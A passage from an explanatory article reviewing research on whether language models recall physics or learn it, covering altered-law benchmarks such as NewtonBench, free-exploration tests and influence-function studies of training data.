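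This is plausible, but strain may also be harder to calculate. A model can identify a hydrogen bond from a few atoms that lie close together, but to estimate strain it has to add up distortions across the whole molecule. That would make strain harder even for a model trained without chemistry texts. Semakin and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation across molecules. They suggest changing the models' internal representations of these concepts as a more direct test.

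### When the law itself changes

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) popularised tests that change the rules of a task. One of its 11 tasks was addition in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. GPT-4 and the other models of the time usually did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently worse than under the normal ones. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

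To check whether a model had understood the new rule, they also paired each task with a much simpler question that depends on the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). For the ball, the simpler question could be the acceleration of a 3 kg object. If the model answers 30 m/s² but gives a final speed of 20 m/s, it has understood the altered law but failed to use it.

Most newer physics tests hide the altered law and make the model find it, which makes them harder in one respect. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) creates 108 altered laws from 12 real ones by changing operations or constants in the formulas. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of gravity that depends on r^1.5 instead of r², so that doubling the distance reduces the force to about 35% of its original value instead of 25%. The model chooses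 masses and distances, receives the resulting force, and runs as many experiments as it chooses before proposing a formula.

"Easy" laws differ from the real law by one or two changes, and "hard" laws by several more. In the complex systems, other equations come between the experiment and the hidden law. The table shows how often four of the 11 models found the correct form of the law.

| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard |
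|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 83.3% | 68.8% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 66.7% | 61.8% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.7% |

GPT-5 can't have recalled these laws, so its results are good evidence against pure recall. But it may have recalled the familiar formula and adjusted it. In the example above, a model that starts from F = Gm₁m₂/r² has to correct only one exponent. The weaker results for hard laws fit this explanation, but Zheng and colleagues note that these laws are also more complicated, which would make them harder to find from any starting point.

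Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the stronger models. When Zheng and colleagues added a tool for running code, GPT-4.1's average score rose from 5.3% to 16.1%, but the stronger o4-mini's fell from 47.5% to 43.3%. They found that capable models with the tool tended to settle too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

Dong Zhang tested newer models in July 2026, this time with descriptions in everyday language. In one imaginary world, force is proportional to velocity, so F = mv replaces F = ma. Each model received 12 observations, such as a block moving at full speed the instant someone pulls it, and had to work out a set of rules, restate them precisely and use them to make numerical predictions. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts.

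Only six of the 15 attempts passed, and the failures had different causes. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three because its rules were untidy or repetitive. Claude found the right rules every time, but in two attempts it distorted or dropped a rule when restating them. Gemini brought back F = ma in four of its five attempts. If we count only the physics, nine attempts succeeded.

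When Gemini failed, it fell back on a general law, as the textbook account predicts for a model that recalls its physics too readily. Its failures don't look like the reuse of memorised solutions. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, warn that models may reuse such solutions when given new variants of a problem.

A second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier objects fall faster. Again, six attempts passed, four of them by GPT-5.5. This test partly measures how well models follow instructions, because they also had to avoid modern physics terms. Claude lost marks in one attempt for writing "denser" and for mentioning the modern answer in order to set it aside.

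In the third world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a cup and the radius of an orbit. None of the 15 attempts passed. Across 60 numerical predictions, the models always got the direction of change right but got its size wrong 23 times, usually because they assumed that the shrinking quantity was energy.

If the swing of a mass on a spring shrinks by 1% per second, a 10 cm swing becomes 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks by 1% per second instead, the swing is still about 6.1 cm, because energy depends on the square of the swing and the swing therefore shrinks only half as fast. Both answers correctly have the swing shrinking. Buehler's experiment on materials also tested only the direction of each effect. These results show that a model can get every direction right and still calculate with the wrong relation.

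But the errors were not universal. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with the ratio from ordinary physics. The samples are also small, and language models did most of the judging. A human decided disputed cases when the judges disagreed too often.

None of these tests is quite the same as the altered ball problem, where the prompt states the new law and the model only has to apply it. Here the model has to find the law, which requires running good experiments or reading observations carefully, as well as departing from the textbook. A model could fail at the experiments or observations even if it has no trouble departing from the textbook.

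### Noticing that a law has changed

Yang, Wang and colleagues gave models even less help in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026). They put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them to explore, without saying that anything was unusual. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law differed from ordinary physics. In one, a force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly paused the force.

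GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. Astra identified the law in 19.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 16.7%, but none of Claude's reports had enough experimental support.

The run records suggest that poor investigation caused many of the failures. In the scene with the red ball, Astra saw the ball restart unexpectedly, postponed its planned test and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan. Gemini stopped after an average of 11 of its 100 turns. When the researchers told Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%.

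Assuming ordinary physics does not fully explain why the models missed the altered laws, because some reports claimed an altered law even in the one scene where physics was normal. In that scene, the judge, another language model, rejected 36.1% of the reports because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. DeepSeek Flash, for example, decided that a grey tile had lower friction after comparing pushes on a ball that was already moving.

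Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMent*, reached a similar diagnosis without altering any laws. Seven models had to answer questions about 105 simulated mechanics scenes by applying forces and taking measurements. Their accuracy ranged from 25% to 67%. The researchers attribute the errors to hasty answers, inefficient exploration and inconsistent use of the simulator's feedback, rather than to gaps in the models' concepts. A low score in an interactive test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned a general law.

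### Tracing answers to training documents

Instead of inferring from a model's answers what it has memorised, researchers can look for the training documents that made an answer more likely. Removing each document and training the model again would be far too expensive, so they estimate the effect with influence functions. These approximate how an answer's probability would change if one document had counted slightly more during training:

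influence(d, q) = −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here f(q) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular answer to question q, and L(d) is its error on document d. ∇ gives the direction and rate at which each of these changes as the weights change. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights, and so how much changing the weights would raise the error on the other documents.

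Suppose a model has a single weight, and raising it increases f(q) at a rate of 2 and reduces the error on the document at a rate of 3, so ∇L(d) = −3. If H is 6, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. The influence is positive because learning from the document raises the weight, which also favours the answer. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to invert exactly, so researchers have to approximate the inverse.

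If the model has memorised that a ball falling 20 m reaches 20 m/s, documents that contain this pairing should strongly influence its answer for 20 m but not for 37 m. If it has learned a method, a worked solution for a 45 m fall should help with both.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Laura Ruis and colleagues, examined which training documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters, and the study covered five million of their training documents. The answer to each factual question depended on its own set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. Many instead showed how to solve such problems, with formulas or code, and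 the same document tended to influence answers to different questions of the same type.

This is some of the best evidence that models learn methods from examples and don't just store the answers. But five million documents are a small part of what such a model reads, so an answer missing from the sample could appear elsewhere in the training data. The mathematical questions involved basic tasks such as finding the slope of a line, whereas a physics problem also requires the model to recognise which method applies. Measuring a document's influence also doesn't show what the model learned from it. A worked solution that uses v² = 2gh could teach the model the law, a template or a rule of thumb about typical speeds.

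Later work using a different method supports parts of this picture. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) fine-tuned models on facts about materials, such as which properties a compound has. The models were then more accurate when the correct answer had appeared more often as an answer in the training data, but how often the compound in the question had appeared made no difference. We would expect this if factual recall depends on documents that contain the answer.

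*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before giving them ordinary text, code or mathematics, and this improved the later training. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, so whatever the models carried over must have been more general than facts. This makes it more plausible that a model can learn formulas from one kind of document and how to use them from another.
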